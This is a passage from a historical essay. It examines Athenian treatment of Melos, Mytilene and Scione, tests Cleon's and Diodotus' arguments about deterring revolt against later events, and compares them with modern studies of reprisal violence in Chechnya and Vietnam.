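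Bosworth argues that the Greek refers to equal compulsion, not equal strength. In 421 both Athens and Sparta badly needed peace, so they could discuss which terms were fair. In 425 only the Spartans needed it, because their men were trapped on Sphacteria, and the Athenians demanded territory they had given up twenty years earlier. On this reading, the envoys are describing when states consider justice, and nothing was forcing Athens to consider it at Melos. This description is plausible, but it does not justify the attack, and the envoys do not say that it does.

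The Athenians had barred the Melians from appealing to justice, so the Melians argued that justice was in Athens' interest. Everyone gains, they said, if people in danger can appeal to fairness, and the Athenians might need to do so themselves, because they would suffer terrible vengeance if they fell. The Athenian envoys replied that they were not worried, because a ruling power such as Sparta is less terrible to those it defeats than subjects are to masters they overthrow. This was a curious thing to say while threatening to destroy Melos, and the Athenians had reason to remember it when they expected defeat in 405.

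### The offer, and why neutrality was not enough

The Melians asked how serving could be as good for them as ruling was for Athens. The Athenian envoys answered that by submitting, the Melians would escape the worst, and that Athens would gain by not destroying them. The envoys later offered terms under which Melos would keep its land and pay tribute as a subject ally, like most of the other islands.

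The Melians proposed to be friends with Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenian envoys refused because Melian friendship would harm Athens more than Melian hostility. Athens's subjects believed that any city still independent was strong enough to defend itself, and that Athens left it alone out of fear. If an island as weak as Melos could defy the greatest naval power in Greece, the subjects would conclude that they could too.

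The envoys wanted to conquer Melos because of what other people would infer from its freedom, so proof that the Melians had never given Sparta money would have made little difference to them. This is an argument from deterrence, but unlike Cleon's, it does not require the victims to have done anything. The Melians saw this and asked whether Athens' subjects really made no distinction between a city unconnected to Athens and cities that were Athenian colonies or conquered rebels. The envoys replied that the subjects thought one had as much right on its side as the other.

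The envoys offered no example of a subject who had reasoned like this. Melos had been independent throughout the war, and Thucydides mentions no revolt in the Cyclades in those fifteen years. At Olympia, the Mytileneans explained their revolt by what Athens had done to its allies, not by its failure to take other islands. The Athenians had also created much of the embarrassment themselves. By 416 Melos had survived an Athenian invasion and ignored a demand for tribute. Had Athens done neither, Melos would merely have been an island outside the empire.

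The Melians then warned that Athens would make enemies of every remaining neutral, since each would see what had happened to Melos and expect to be next. The Athenian envoys replied that they worried little about the mainland cities, which were free and so would be slow to take precautions against Athens. They were more afraid of independent islanders and resentful subjects, who were likely to act rashly. The reply is reasonable for the Aegean, where hardly any independent islands were left to frighten, but it is weaker as a general policy, since the fear of being next had already helped drive the Mytileneans to revolt.

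### Hope, the gods and Sparta

The Melians then stopped arguing about Athenian interests and defended their decision to resist. They said that if Athens risked so much to keep its empire, and its subjects risked so much to escape it, free men would be cowards to submit without trying everything. The Athenian envoys answered that honour is at stake only in a contest between equals, and that for Melos the question was survival.

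The Melians said that luck sometimes evens out unequal numbers, and that they could still hope if they acted but not if they surrendered. The envoys called hope "danger's comforter" and said that people with plenty in reserve could survive relying on it, but those who staked everything on it learned its dangers only after it had ruined them. Diodotus had said much the same about rebels, but he concluded that threats would not stop them, whereas the envoys evidently expected a clear enough threat to stop the Melians from resisting.

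The Melians trusted the gods to help them because they were just men fighting unjust ones. The envoys replied that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, by a law of nature that Athens had not made and that the Melians would follow themselves if they had the power. Bosworth shows that non-Athenians shared this idea. In an earlier speech in Thucydides, the Syracusan leader Hermocrates, an opponent of Athens, says that it is human nature to rule those who give way. But he adds that resisting attack is equally natural, and he blames people who submit too readily, so his argument also supports the Melians' decision to resist.

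The Melians' most practical argument was that Sparta would help them. They said the Spartans would be ashamed to abandon their kin and would lose the confidence of their friends if they betrayed a colony. Melos was close to the Peloponnese, and the sea was wide enough for ships to slip past a blockade. If the Spartans could not get through, they could attack Attica or the Athenian allies that Brasidas had not reached. The Athenian envoys answered that no people was better than the Spartans at calling what suited them just, and that the Spartans avoided danger and would not cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea. They added that Athens had never abandoned a siege for fear of an attack elsewhere.

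The Athenian envoys were right that Sparta would not help Melos. That same summer the Athenian garrison at Pylos, on the Spartans' own coast, plundered Spartan territory, and the Spartans still would not break the peace. They only announced that any of their people who wished could plunder the Athenians. In the winter they marched to the border of Argos, found the sacrifices unfavourable and went home.

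After the Athenian envoys withdrew, the Melians discussed the matter and gave the same answer as before. They would not give up the freedom of a seven-hundred-year-old city in a moment. They trusted the gods and the Spartans, and again offered friendship and neutrality. The envoys replied that only the Melians thought the future more certain than what was in front of their eyes.

### Who was refusing

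Overconfidence is one explanation for this answer, but the Melians who gave it also had more to lose by accepting the offer than most of the city did. Suppose again that freedom is worth 100 and death 0. If an ordinary Melian valued life as a tributary ally at 70, he would have wanted to fight only if he thought the chance of success was above 0.7. An oligarch who expected Athens to bring the people to power might have valued the same terms at only 20, so he would have fought at any chance above 0.2 and could have refused without overestimating the help Sparta would send.

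These scores are guesses, and Thucydides does not report what the people of Melos thought. But the envoys said that the oligarchs had kept the offer from the people because the people might like it, and the Melians did not contradict this. Some readers think Thucydides included the detail to remind his audience of Diodotus' distinction between the people and the few. That distinction applies better at Melos than at Mytilene, because the people of Mytilene had fought for the rebels before they forced a surrender, while the people of Melos had no say in whether to accept terms that would have saved their lives.

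### The siege

The generals built a wall around the city, dividing the work among the allied contingents. Most of the army then left, and a force of Athenians and allies stayed to guard the city by land and sea.

One night that summer the Melians attacked the part of the Athenian lines opposite the market, killed some of the guards, and carried grain and other supplies back into the city. The Athenians improved their watch, but in the winter the Melians took another weakly held section. Athens sent reinforcements under Philocrates, who pressed the siege hard. According to Thucydides, there was also treachery inside the city, and the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The food had probably run out, because in the spring of 414 the comic poet Aristophanes could expect his audience to laugh at a joke about "Melian hunger."

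The Athenians killed all the grown men they had captured. The Greek word for "grown men" usually means men of military age, so it is unclear what happened to the old men. The Athenians sold the women and children into slavery and later sent five hundred colonists to Melos.

We do not know how many men had stayed for the siege. But even 1,000 infantry, at the rates Athens had paid at Potidaea, and ten triremes would have been expensive:

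10 talents for the infantry + 10 talents for the ships = 20 talents a month

At that rate a six-month siege would have cost 120 talents, eight years of the tribute that Athens had demanded from Melos. The expedition made little financial sense as a way to collect 15 talents a year, so if it was worthwhile, it was for its effect on other cities or for the land.

### What the threat did to the siege

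Before the siege, the Athenians followed a policy close to the best one in the simple model. They offered tolerable terms for immediate submission and threatened ruin for resistance. The threat was credible because they had recently killed the men of Scione, in 421, after a long siege. The envoys warned the Melians of destruction and ruin but never explicitly said that they would execute the men. Bosworth thinks the wording shows clearly that they meant the total destruction of Melos, while de Ste. Croix doubted that they had decided this in advance.

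The problem Diodotus had described arose once the Melians refused to submit. To give them a reason to surrender early, the Athenians would have had to keep offering a lighter penalty, and Thucydides records no new offer after the wall went up. If the Melians believed they had lost their only chance of mercy when the envoys left, they had nothing to gain by surrendering in the autumn, while every raid that brought in grain gave the Spartans more time to change their minds. Their conduct is consistent with this, since they attacked twice and surrendered only when hunger, Athenian reinforcements and traitors had left them little choice.

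Bosworth contrasts the Melians with the people of Carystus, a town in Euboea, who in 490 refused to join a Persian attack on their neighbours. When the Persians ravaged their land, they changed their minds and submitted, and their city survived. Bosworth takes this as a lesson in prudence that the Melians failed to learn. But submitting saved the Carystians only because the Persians still accepted their surrender after they had refused once. Thucydides does not say whether the Athenians would have done the same at Melos in, say, the first month of the siege, or whether the Melians asked them to.

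The surrender suggests that some Melians still hoped for mercy, perhaps because most of the Mytileneans had survived after surrendering on similar terms. A city under siege after 416 had less reason to expect mercy. As far as we know, the traitors at Melos gained nothing for their fellow citizens, which would have discouraged others from letting the Athenians in.

### Why kill them after they had surrendered?

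The envoys' arguments explain why Athens invaded Melos, but not why it killed the men. If Athens' subjects saw Melian independence as a sign of Athenian weakness, making Melos pay tribute under a garrison would have been enough to change their minds. Thucydides gives no reason for the killing.

The Athenians most likely killed the men of Melos so that others would believe their threats. Cleon had asked the assembly to punish the Mytileneans in a way they had never been warned about. The Melians were warned, and they still refused Athens's terms. If Athens had then given them the same terms, the next city might have concluded that it could refuse, hold out for half a year and lose nothing. *Athens and Melos* likewise interprets the killing as a guarantee against resistance elsewhere, and also as a punishment for the Melian government's obstinacy. But this only explains why the Melians had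 to end up worse off than if they had accepted. The Athenians could have done that by confiscating the land, pulling down the walls and executing the leaders, as they did at Mytilene, or by expelling everyone, as they did at Potidaea.

The lesson was also of limited use, because it mainly concerned cities that had not yet submitted, and few of these were left in the Aegean. Subject allies thinking of revolt could learn little from it that they had not already learned from the example of Scione.

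Land may have been another motive. The Athenians who drew rents from Lesbos needed the farmers alive, but the colonists on Melos lived there and did not need Melian tenants. Replacing the population also left nobody on the island who would want revenge, which Cleon had worried an injured enemy would seek if left alive. But Thucydides says the colonists came later, so we cannot tell whether the Athenians killed the men to take the land or decided to settle it only afterwards. The Athenians may also have been angry that the Melians had raided their lines twice and that they had to pay for reinforcements.

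The Melians were no guiltier than the Mytileneans, since they had neither broken an oath to Athens nor revolted. Yet Thucydides reports no debate in Athens about Melos, before the expedition or after the surrender, and he doesn't say that the Athenians reconsidered, as they had over Mytilene in 427.

### Who gave the order?

Thucydides does not say who decided to kill the men. In *Athens and Melos*, Bosworth states that the assembly did, as it had for Mytilene, and that a week or two must have passed before its decree reached the army. This is a good inference, because Athenian generals who settled matters on their own risked anger at home, as at Potidaea, or even prosecution. But the assembly could also have given the generals Cleomedes and Tisias their instructions before they sailed, in which case it would have voted for the killing before the siege began.

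Some Melians must have survived, since enough of them returned in 404 to restore the city. Bosworth uses the delay to explain how. He suggests that the commanders felt some sympathy for the Melians who had made overtures to them, and let a number escape before the order came. There is no direct evidence for this. Others could have escaped during the siege, and Thucydides says that the Athenians killed only those they captured.

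Later writers blamed Alcibiades, the young aristocrat who became the chief advocate of the Sicilian expedition. Plutarch, writing some five centuries afterwards, says that Alcibiades supported the decree. A speech attributed to the orator Andocides, but almost certainly not by him, says that Alcibiades recommended enslaving the Melians, then bought one of the captive women and had a son by her. The speaker treats Alcibiades as still active in Athens, but Alcibiades sailed for Sicily in the summer of 415, only months after Melos fell, so there was hardly time for a child to be born. Bosworth finds the tradition suspect and notes that we have no way to check it. Alcibiades may have backed the decree, as many Athenians presumably did, but the story looks like the kind people told about him once he was notorious.

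### Whom did Thucydides blame?

Most readers have taken the dialogue as an indictment of Athens. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek critic of the first century BC, thought the envoys' arguments so disgraceful that no Athenian general could have used them. Grote agreed that Thucydides had invented them, to show a disdainful conqueror at the height of his confidence. Andrewes (1960), in *The Melian Dialogue and Perikles' Last Speech*, thought the immediate context could not explain the dialogue's oddness. He read it as a stage in Thucydides' struggle to reconcile his admiration for the empire with a feeling that empire was somehow immoral.

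Bosworth argues almost the opposite, that the Athenian envoys' harshness was in a limited sense humanitarian. The assembly had already decided to take Melos, and the generals could not go home and explain that the Melians had a good case. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides in 1629, had made the same point, that the only thing left to discuss was whether the generals would take it by fair means or foul. The envoys were talking to a small group of men with a strong interest in resisting, and had to frighten them into accepting terms that would spare everyone a siege. Bosworth compares their harshness favourably with the threats that Shakespeare's Henry V makes outside Harfleur.

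Bosworth also thinks that Thucydides blamed the Melian leaders. When Thracian mercenaries massacred the people of Mycalessus, a small town in Boeotia, in 413, Thucydides dwelt on the boys killed in their school and called the disaster as lamentable as any in the war. He reported the killing of the Melians in one flat sentence. Bosworth explains the difference by saying that nobody at Mycalessus could have seen the attack coming, but the Melians could have avoided their disaster.

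Bosworth is persuasive about what the envoys were trying to do. If the Melians had accepted their terms, nobody would have died, and polite language would not have served the Melians better. He is less persuasive about the blame. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will not return this child unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend could give the parents the same advice in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot, because he is the one withholding the child. Critics of Bosworth have applied this to the envoys, who talk about the danger to Melos as if they had no control over it. The envoys speak throughout as "we", and never suggest that they regret their orders or that the assembly has left them no choice.

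Thucydides' flat sentence about the killings proves little either, since he is just as brief about Scione. If he blamed the Melian leaders for gambling on hope, he also invited a comparison with the Athenians by turning next to their decision, that same winter, to conquer Sicily, though most of them did not know how large the island was.

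## Did rebels and subjects behave as the speakers predicted?

Athens faced two more waves of revolt before the war ended, one in the north in 424–423 and a much larger one in 412. The Athenians killed the men of one city they recaptured and spared the people of several others, so we can compare what the allies did with what Cleon and Diodotus predicted. The comparison is rough, because the cities differed in many ways and Thucydides seldom knew what the people inside them were thinking.

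### Mende and Scione

Scione and Mende were neighbours on Pallene, a narrow peninsula in the north. The Athenians held Potidaea at its neck and controlled the sea, so the towns were almost as exposed as islands. In the spring of 423 Athens and Sparta agreed on a truce, and two days later Scione went over to Brasidas. Brasidas insisted that the revolt had come before the truce, and the Spartans offered arbitration. According to Thucydides, the Athenians refused because they were furious that even islanders now dared to revolt, trusting in Sparta's useless strength on land. Cleon then carried a decree to capture the city and put the Scionaeans to death.

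At Mytilene, Cleon had wanted to kill people who had already surrendered. Athens had condemned the Scionaeans to death before the siege began, so their case is a better test of how the threat of death affects a city under attack.

Mende revolted while the Athenians were still preparing their expedition. If the Mendaeans had heard about the decree, it did not stop them. Thucydides says they took courage from Brasidas' refusal to hand Scione back. He adds that the conspirators were few and had been plotting for so long that they feared discovery, so they forced the revolt on the majority. The conspirators expected Athens to punish them even if they stopped, so a harsher penalty for revolt would have deterred them only if stopping had been safer.

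Brasidas sent the women and children of both towns to Olynthus, on the mainland, and gave the defenders 500 Peloponnesian heavy infantry and 300 light troops under Polydamidas. He then took most of his army to help the king of Macedon in a separate war. Bosworth notes that the evacuation must have been incomplete, because the Athenians later found women and children in Scione to enslave.

The Athenians arrived with fifty ships, a thousand heavy infantry, six hundred archers and some mercenaries. On the first day they attacked a hill outside Mende, and Thucydides says they narrowly escaped defeat. On the second day they plundered the countryside, and nobody came out to stop them, partly because the townspeople were quarrelling. On the third day Polydamidas was drawing up his men to attack when one of the popular party told him they would not go out and did not want a war. Polydamidas grabbed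 him by the arm and knocked him about. The people seized their weapons and attacked the Peloponnesians and the oligarchs, who fled to the citadel.

Mende then opened its gates without asking for terms. The Athenian soldiers sacked the town, and Thucydides says the generals had some difficulty stopping them from massacring the inhabitants. Afterwards the Athenians let the Mendaeans keep their civil rights and told them to hold their own trials of the people suspected of starting the revolt.

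Scione held out for nearly two years. The Athenians had finished their wall around it by the end of the summer of 423, and the city fell in the summer of 421. They killed the adult men, enslaved the women and children, and gave the land to the refugees from Plataea. We don't know how many troops they had kept there, but even five hundred infantry, at the rates Athens had paid at Potidaea, would have been expensive:

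500 men × 2 drachmae × 30 days = 30,000 drachmae = 5 talents a month

Over twenty months that comes to 100 talents, before counting any ships. Mende had cost the Athenians three days.

### How much the comparison supports Diodotus

Diodotus had predicted that the people would turn against a revolt that the few forced on them, and that rebels who expected to die would hold out to the end. Mende fits the first prediction and Scione the second. But the death sentence on Scione was not the only difference between the two cities.

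The Scionaeans wanted to revolt. When Brasidas arrived, they gave him a gold crown as the liberator of Greece, and Thucydides says that even those who had disapproved came to share the general confidence. They might have held out for a long time even without Cleon's decree. The people of Mende had never been asked whether they wanted to revolt, and they seem to have turned on the rebels when they did because Polydamidas lost his temper.

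The foreign troops may also have had opposite effects at Mende and Scione. At Mende they provoked the people into changing sides. Most of the garrison then broke out of the citadel and got into Scione by night, where they could have stopped anyone who wanted to open the gates to the Athenians.

The Scionaeans may also have held out so long because they hoped for rescue. Brasidas had refused to give Scione up and the Spartans had publicly claimed it, so the Scionaeans had reason to expect a relieving army, or at least a treaty that protected them. Bosworth points out that there is no record of any Spartan attempt to relieve the city. The peace of 421 let Brasidas' soldiers leave but abandoned the Scionaeans to Athens, and the city fell shortly afterwards. That timing is at least as consistent with waiting for Sparta as with resisting because they were sure to die.

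Bosworth also thinks the mild treatment of Mende must have given the Scionaeans some hope that Athens would not enforce the decree. If so, they had a reason to surrender early but did not, which counts against Diodotus. But the Mendaeans had fought the garrison and opened their gates, and no decree had condemned them by name, so the Scionaeans could not be confident of the same leniency.

The Mendaeans also did not know that Athens would spare them. They had revolted after Scione and during a truce, which made the Athenians even angrier, and the generals had promised them nothing. They may have acted from rage at Polydamidas without considering the consequences, and the Athenian soldiers nearly killed them anyway. Together the two cases are fair evidence for Diodotus' claim that the people and the few could want different things, but weaker evidence that a death sentence prolongs a siege,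 since Scione had other reasons to resist.

### Rebels who believed what they wished

The northern revolts had begun in the late summer of 424, when Acanthus went over to Brasidas, and the unrest spread after he took Amphipolis the following winter. According to Thucydides, Athens' subjects heard about his gentleness and the terms he had given Amphipolis, and sent him secret messages, each wanting to be the first to revolt. They convinced themselves that Athens would send no force against them, because the Athenians had just lost a battle in Boeotia and Brasidas was telling people, falsely, that they had been afraid to face his army at Nisaea, the port of Megara. Thucydides thought this was wishful thinking, and remarked that people habitually "entrust to careless hope what they long for" and use reason to dismiss what they dislike.

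This is close to Diodotus' account of why penalties fail. The passage also supports him in a way he could not have foreseen, because Brasidas won cities quickly by offering mild terms. But Brasidas had an easier task than Athens, since he was offering to free these cities from someone else and did not need to deter them from leaving him.

Cleon could have replied that all these cities revolted after the assembly had spared Mytilene. If Athens had killed every man there in 427, perhaps the northern allies would have been too frightened to write to Brasidas. This is possible, but the order of events is weak evidence for it. Three years passed after the assembly's decision without a comparable wave of revolts, and the northern cities rebelled only after a Spartan army arrived. They also already had a harsh example, since the Athenians had executed the leading Mytileneans and taken most of the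 island's land.

Cleon's warning about surviving enemies has better support. Thucydides reports that in 424 exiles from Mytilene and the rest of Lesbos hired mercenaries and captured Rhoeteum, a town on the Hellespont, though they soon gave it back (Mynott 2013, *Eighth year of the war, 424–23*). These men were still fighting Athens three years after the surrender. But they had escaped from Lesbos, so they might also have survived a decree to kill everyone in the city, and it would have given them more to avenge.

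### Did Melos make Athens safer?

Thucydides mentions no revolt among the island allies in the two and a half years after the fall of Melos. There had been none in the five years before it either, so this does not show that the killing deterred revolt. In 413 the Athenians lost their entire expedition to Sicily, including most of their best ships and crews.

That winter, Thucydides says, the subjects were ready to revolt "even beyond their ability" and refused to accept that Athens could last through the next summer. Neutral cities felt they should join the war too, because they believed Athens would have attacked them next if it had won in Sicily. The Melians had warned of roughly this. The Athenian envoys had answered that free cities on the mainland would be slow to take precautions, and they were partly right, since the neutrals waited until Athens looked beaten. Thucydides connects the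 neutrals' fear with Sicily, though, and doesn't mention Melos.

Chios, the last of the allies with an independent fleet, revolted in the summer of 412. The few had been negotiating secretly with Sparta, and they arranged for the council to be in session when Alcibiades, an exile now working for the Spartans, sailed in unannounced with a small squadron. Thucydides says the many were amazed and confounded. Alcibiades and the Spartan commander told the council that many more ships were coming, but did not mention that the Athenians had blockaded those ships in port. Erythrae and Clazomenae, on the coast opposite, immediately revolted too.

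The Chians then took thirteen ships to Lesbos, partly, Thucydides says, because they wanted as many cities as possible to share the danger. They first won over Methymna, which had stayed loyal to Athens throughout the earlier revolt, and then Mytilene.

The Chians knew well what Athens did to cities that resisted, since ten of their ships had sailed against Mende and Scione and six against Melos. Yet Thucydides did not consider them reckless for revolting. He praised them as one of the few peoples who had stayed sensible in prosperity, and said that they had not risked a revolt until they had many brave allies and saw that even the Athenians no longer denied how desperate their position was. Like many others, the Chians wrongly expected Athens to collapse soon.

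The Chians seem to have judged, on good evidence, that their revolt would probably succeed, and people who expect to win will risk a terrible penalty for losing. This counts against Diodotus's view that hope made every rebel irrational, and equally against the view that massacres kept the empire together.

Sicily is also why we can't isolate the effect of Melos. In the arithmetic used earlier, an ally that valued loyalty at 70 would revolt if it put its chance of success above 0.7 when it expected death for failing, or above 0.4 when it expected terms. Suppose the news from Sicily affected three such allies differently:

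| Chance of success before Sicily | Chance after Sicily | If failure means death | If failure means terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | stays loyal | stays loyal |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | stays loyal | revolts |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | revolts | revolts |

Only the ally in the middle row is loyal because of the massacre. Thucydides describes the cities that revolted, and he would have had no particular reason to mention a city that considered revolt and decided against it. The massacre may therefore have deterred some allies from revolting in 412 without anyone recording it. To find out, we would need to know what the allies would have done if Athens had lost in Sicily without having killed the Melians, or had killed them and never gone to Sicily. Too many other things also changed at once, including the Spartan fort at Decelea in Attica and Persian money for Sparta's fleet.

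The revolts show that the example of Melos was not enough to keep the allies loyal once Athens looked weak. The Athenians do not seem to have expected it to be. When they heard that Chios had revolted, they assumed the other allies would revolt too. They lifted the ban on using a reserve of a thousand talents, which they had refused to touch throughout the war, and voted to man as many ships as they could.

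### Mytilene's second revolt

An Athenian fleet of twenty-five ships soon sailed into Mytilene's harbour without warning, defeated the Chian ships there and took the city "almost without a blow", according to Thucydides. In the revolt of 428 the Mytileneans had held out for about a year.

The Athenians had pulled down Mytilene's walls and taken its fleet in 427. This explains the lack of resistance in the second revolt more simply than gratitude does, though Diodotus' supporters might have said that the people had no wish to fight because Athens had spared them last time. The revolt also shows that the survivors posed little danger without outside help.

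The Athenians restored the previous order on Lesbos, and Thucydides reports no mass execution. At Clazomenae they took the inhabitants back to their town, except for the leaders of the revolt, who escaped. The Athenians were following something like Diodotus' advice in the worst crisis of the war, when a frightening example might have seemed most useful. They could not sustain long sieges, and they needed cities that could still pay.

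Leniency did not make all the Lesbians loyal. Thucydides mentions that some of them soon proposed another revolt to the Spartan admiral, but the Corinthians and the other allies had no enthusiasm for it after the first failure. Meanwhile, some citizens of Chios, which the Athenians were blockading and plundering, were plotting to bring their city back to the Athenian side. They must have thought that Athens would treat at least some of them tolerably, despite Scione and Melos.

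### The Athenians expect the same

The Athenians recovered from the revolts better than anyone expected and fought on for another seven years. Then, in 405, Lysander captured nearly all their ships on a beach at Aegospotami, in the Hellespont, while the crews were ashore looking for food. The main account is Xenophon's *Hellenica*. Xenophon was an Athenian and probably a young man at the time, though he later lived for many years under Spartan protection.

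Lysander asked his allies what to do with the prisoners. The allies accused the Athenians of voting to cut off the right hand of every man they captured, and of throwing the crews of two captured ships overboard. They decided to kill all the Athenian prisoners except Adeimantus, a general who had opposed the vote to cut off hands. Xenophon adds that some people accused Adeimantus of betraying the fleet. The allies' charges concerned recent conduct at sea, so they were not directly punishing the Athenians for Melos.

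When news of the defeat at Aegospotami reached Athens at night, wailing spread from the port to the city, and nobody slept. According to Xenophon, the Athenians mourned less for the dead than for themselves. They thought they would suffer what they had done to the Melians, and to the people of Histiaea, Scione, Torone, Aegina and many other places. Every ally except Samos deserted them. Lysander sent home all the Athenians he found abroad, promising them safety only if they went to Athens, so that the city would run out of food sooner.

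The Athenians now had no ships, no allies and little grain. Xenophon writes that they saw no escape from the fate they had inflicted on others, and that "on this account" they refused to ask for peace even while people were starving to death. Diodotus had predicted that rebels who expected death would behave like this, and his own city was now doing so, partly because of how it had treated other people.

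When the food was gone, the Athenians offered to become Sparta's allies if they could keep their walls. The Spartans sent the envoys back. Archestratus said in the Council that Athens should accept the Spartan demand to tear down ten stadia, a little over a mile, of each of the two long walls that joined the city to its port. The Athenians imprisoned him and banned anyone from proposing it again. They were starving, but the walls were the only thing that would still protect them after they surrendered. The politician Theramenes offered to find out whether the Spartans wanted the walls down to enslave the city or only as a guarantee of good faith. The Athenians now faced the commitment problem as the defeated side, because they could not tell whether a victor who made them defenceless would stop there.

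Theramenes stayed with Lysander for more than three months, waiting, Xenophon says, until the Athenians were hungry enough to agree to anything. The terms he brought home were much worse than those Archestratus had wanted to accept. Athens had to destroy the long walls completely, along with the port's walls, hand over all but twelve ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta in war. If the Athenians had been less afraid, they might have settled months earlier and saved many lives. They had reason to be afraid even without remembering Melos, because Lysander had just executed their captured sailors.

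Corinth and Thebes, with many other Greeks, had wanted to destroy Athens. The Spartans answered that they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service in the Persian invasions. This was probably not their whole reason, since the Plataeans had also fought the Persians and the Spartans had still killed them in 427. Sparta also had something to gain from keeping a weak and obedient Athens on the border of Thebes, an ally that was growing hard to control.

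The Athenian envoys at Melos were right not to fear the worst from Sparta. The states that pressed for Athens to be destroyed were Spartan allies with grievances of their own, and if they had made the decision, the Melians' warning would have come true.

### The return of the Melians

On his way to blockade Athens, Lysander gathered as many Aeginetans as he could find and gave them back their island. Xenophon says he did the same for the Melians and others who had lost their cities. Plutarch, quoted in *Siege of Melos*, includes the Scionaeans and says that all the Greeks were pleased to see these people get their homes back after the Athenians had been driven out.

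The Athenian colony on Melos lasted about eleven years. By replacing the population, Athens removed the people on the island most likely to take revenge, but some Melians survived, and Athens could protect the colonists only while it ruled the sea.

### Ancient verdicts

Xenophon writes that the Athenians had wronged small states "not in retaliation, but in wantonness", for no reason except that those states were allies of Sparta. It isn't clear whether this is his own judgment or what he thinks the besieged Athenians believed. The claim is too simple as history, since Scione had been an Athenian ally and had revolted, and the Melians had offered to stay neutral.

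Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, tried to defend the killings about 380. In *Panegyricus* (translated 1928), he admits that people still condemned Athens for its treatment of Melos and Scione. He answers that both were at war with Athens, and that none of its loyal subjects ever suffered such a disaster. He says that no one could control so many states without punishing offenders, and that Athens deserved praise for being harsh in the fewest possible cases while keeping its empire longer than anyone else.

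The point about loyal subjects matters because a threat works only if those who obey are safe. It is a reasonable defence, at least as policy, of what Athens did at Scione, but not at Melos, which was at war with Athens because Athens had attacked it. Knowing that Athens never massacred loyal subjects would not reassure a neutral city.

The length of the empire proves less than Isocrates supposes. The orator Demosthenes counted seventy-three years of Athenian supremacy, from 477 to 404. By that count, the empire had lasted fifty-six years when Athens killed the men of Scione, and it survived for only seventeen more. Isocrates also says that the Athenians sent colonists to protect depopulated territory and not to enrich themselves. Their gift of Scione's land to the Plataeans supports this claim, but on Melos they depopulated the island themselves and then kept the land.

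Some forty years later, when he was over ninety, Isocrates returned to the subject in *Panathenaicus* (translated 1929). He expected critics to dwell on Melos, Scione and Torone. At Torone, Cleon had sold the women and children in 422 but sent the men to Athens as prisoners. This time Isocrates conceded more, saying that he could not deny every just criticism of Athens and that he would be ashamed to claim it had never done wrong when everyone believed that even the gods were not guiltless.

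Arrian, a Greek historian of the second century AD with no city's conduct to defend, compares earlier disasters with Alexander the Great's destruction of Thebes in 335 BC in *The Anabasis of Alexander*. He thought the capture of Melos and Scione was minor by comparison, since they were only island states, and that it mainly brought disgrace on the captors.

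## What do modern studies of punishment, reprisal and surrender show?

Modern researchers have records of thousands of villages, and a government's violence often hits only some of a group of similar villages. Researchers can therefore sometimes compare the villages that were hit with those that were not, which is impossible for Melos.

Without such a comparison, reprisals can seem to have provoked resistance when they did not. In 1941 the elder of Liakhovo, a Russian village under German occupation, joined some villagers and German soldiers in robbing a partisan base. The partisans killed him and then destroyed a German convoy, and the Germans razed the village with tanks. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, explains that existing bands had split up because German violence made it too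 dangerous to gather in large groups. The historian he follows concluded that the repression worked until the autumn of 1943, when the Germans were visibly losing the war. Athens' allies, too, mostly waited until the Athenian disaster in Sicily to revolt.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005 because it fell on villages for reasons unconnected with the rebels. Gunners at one base followed a doctrine of firing at random times on random days to make movement dangerous. At the other base, many strikes were accidents or the work of drunken soldiers. Lyall recorded 159 strikes on 73 settlements. Another 74 settlements within range were not hit.

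He paired each shelled village with one that resembled it in size, poverty, altitude and recent fighting, among other things. Then he counted rebel attacks in the ninety days before and after each strike:

| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.61 in the shelled villages and by 0.10 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference, 0.51 attacks or about 24 per cent, to the shelling. He also checked whether the rebels had moved to neighbouring villages, and found no sign of it.

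This is good evidence against the common belief that killing civilians always creates more rebels than it stops. It is weaker evidence for Cleon's argument. He wanted to kill the Mytileneans so that other cities would know the penalty for revolt, but villagers could not learn from random shelling what to avoid, because a loyal village was about as likely to be hit as a disloyal one. Lyall suggests that villagers saw from the shelling that the rebels could not protect them, and then pressed the rebels to stop or go elsewhere. This is plausible, since most of the rebels were organised village by village, but he had data only on attacks, not on what villagers said to the fighters.

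Lyall also warns against drawing conclusions about the whole war from ninety-day periods. He cannot say whether a gentler policy would have reduced attacks further, because the Russians never tried one.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found the opposite when they studied more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. American officers living in the districts regularly filled in questionnaires about each hamlet. The military used the answers to rate hamlets on a five-step scale, from full government control to full control by the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. Kocher and his colleagues used pilots' reports to locate air strikes, and counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one strike landed within two kilometres of its centre.

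Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those the Americans bombed in September were still fully under Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Hamlets that the Viet Cong did not fully control in July also tended to move towards them if bombed.

The obvious objection is that the Americans bombed the places where the Viet Cong were strongest, hitting fully insurgent hamlets about ten times as often as fully government ones. Kocher and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. In one, they matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain and earlier levels of control. They again found that bombing helped the Viet Cong, raising by about 13 percentage points the chance that a fully insurgent hamlet would stay that way.

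Their other method used control in July and August to predict the bombing in September, then used the predicted bombing to explain control in December. This works only if the situation in July had no effect on control in December except through the bombing and the situation in September. That is a strong assumption for a guerrilla war, and the results are implausibly large. When the researchers simply divided hamlets into bombed and unbombed, the estimated effect was about nine steps on a scale where the largest possible move is four. The direction of the effect may well be right, but I would not trust its size.

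A later study by Dell and Querubin makes the direction more credible. The algorithm that helped to select targets for air strikes rounded its scores, so two hamlets with almost identical scores could end up in different categories and face different risks of bombing. By comparing such hamlets, they found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared neighbouring military regions where commanders had followed different strategies. Heavy reliance on firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans than an approach that tried to win people over.

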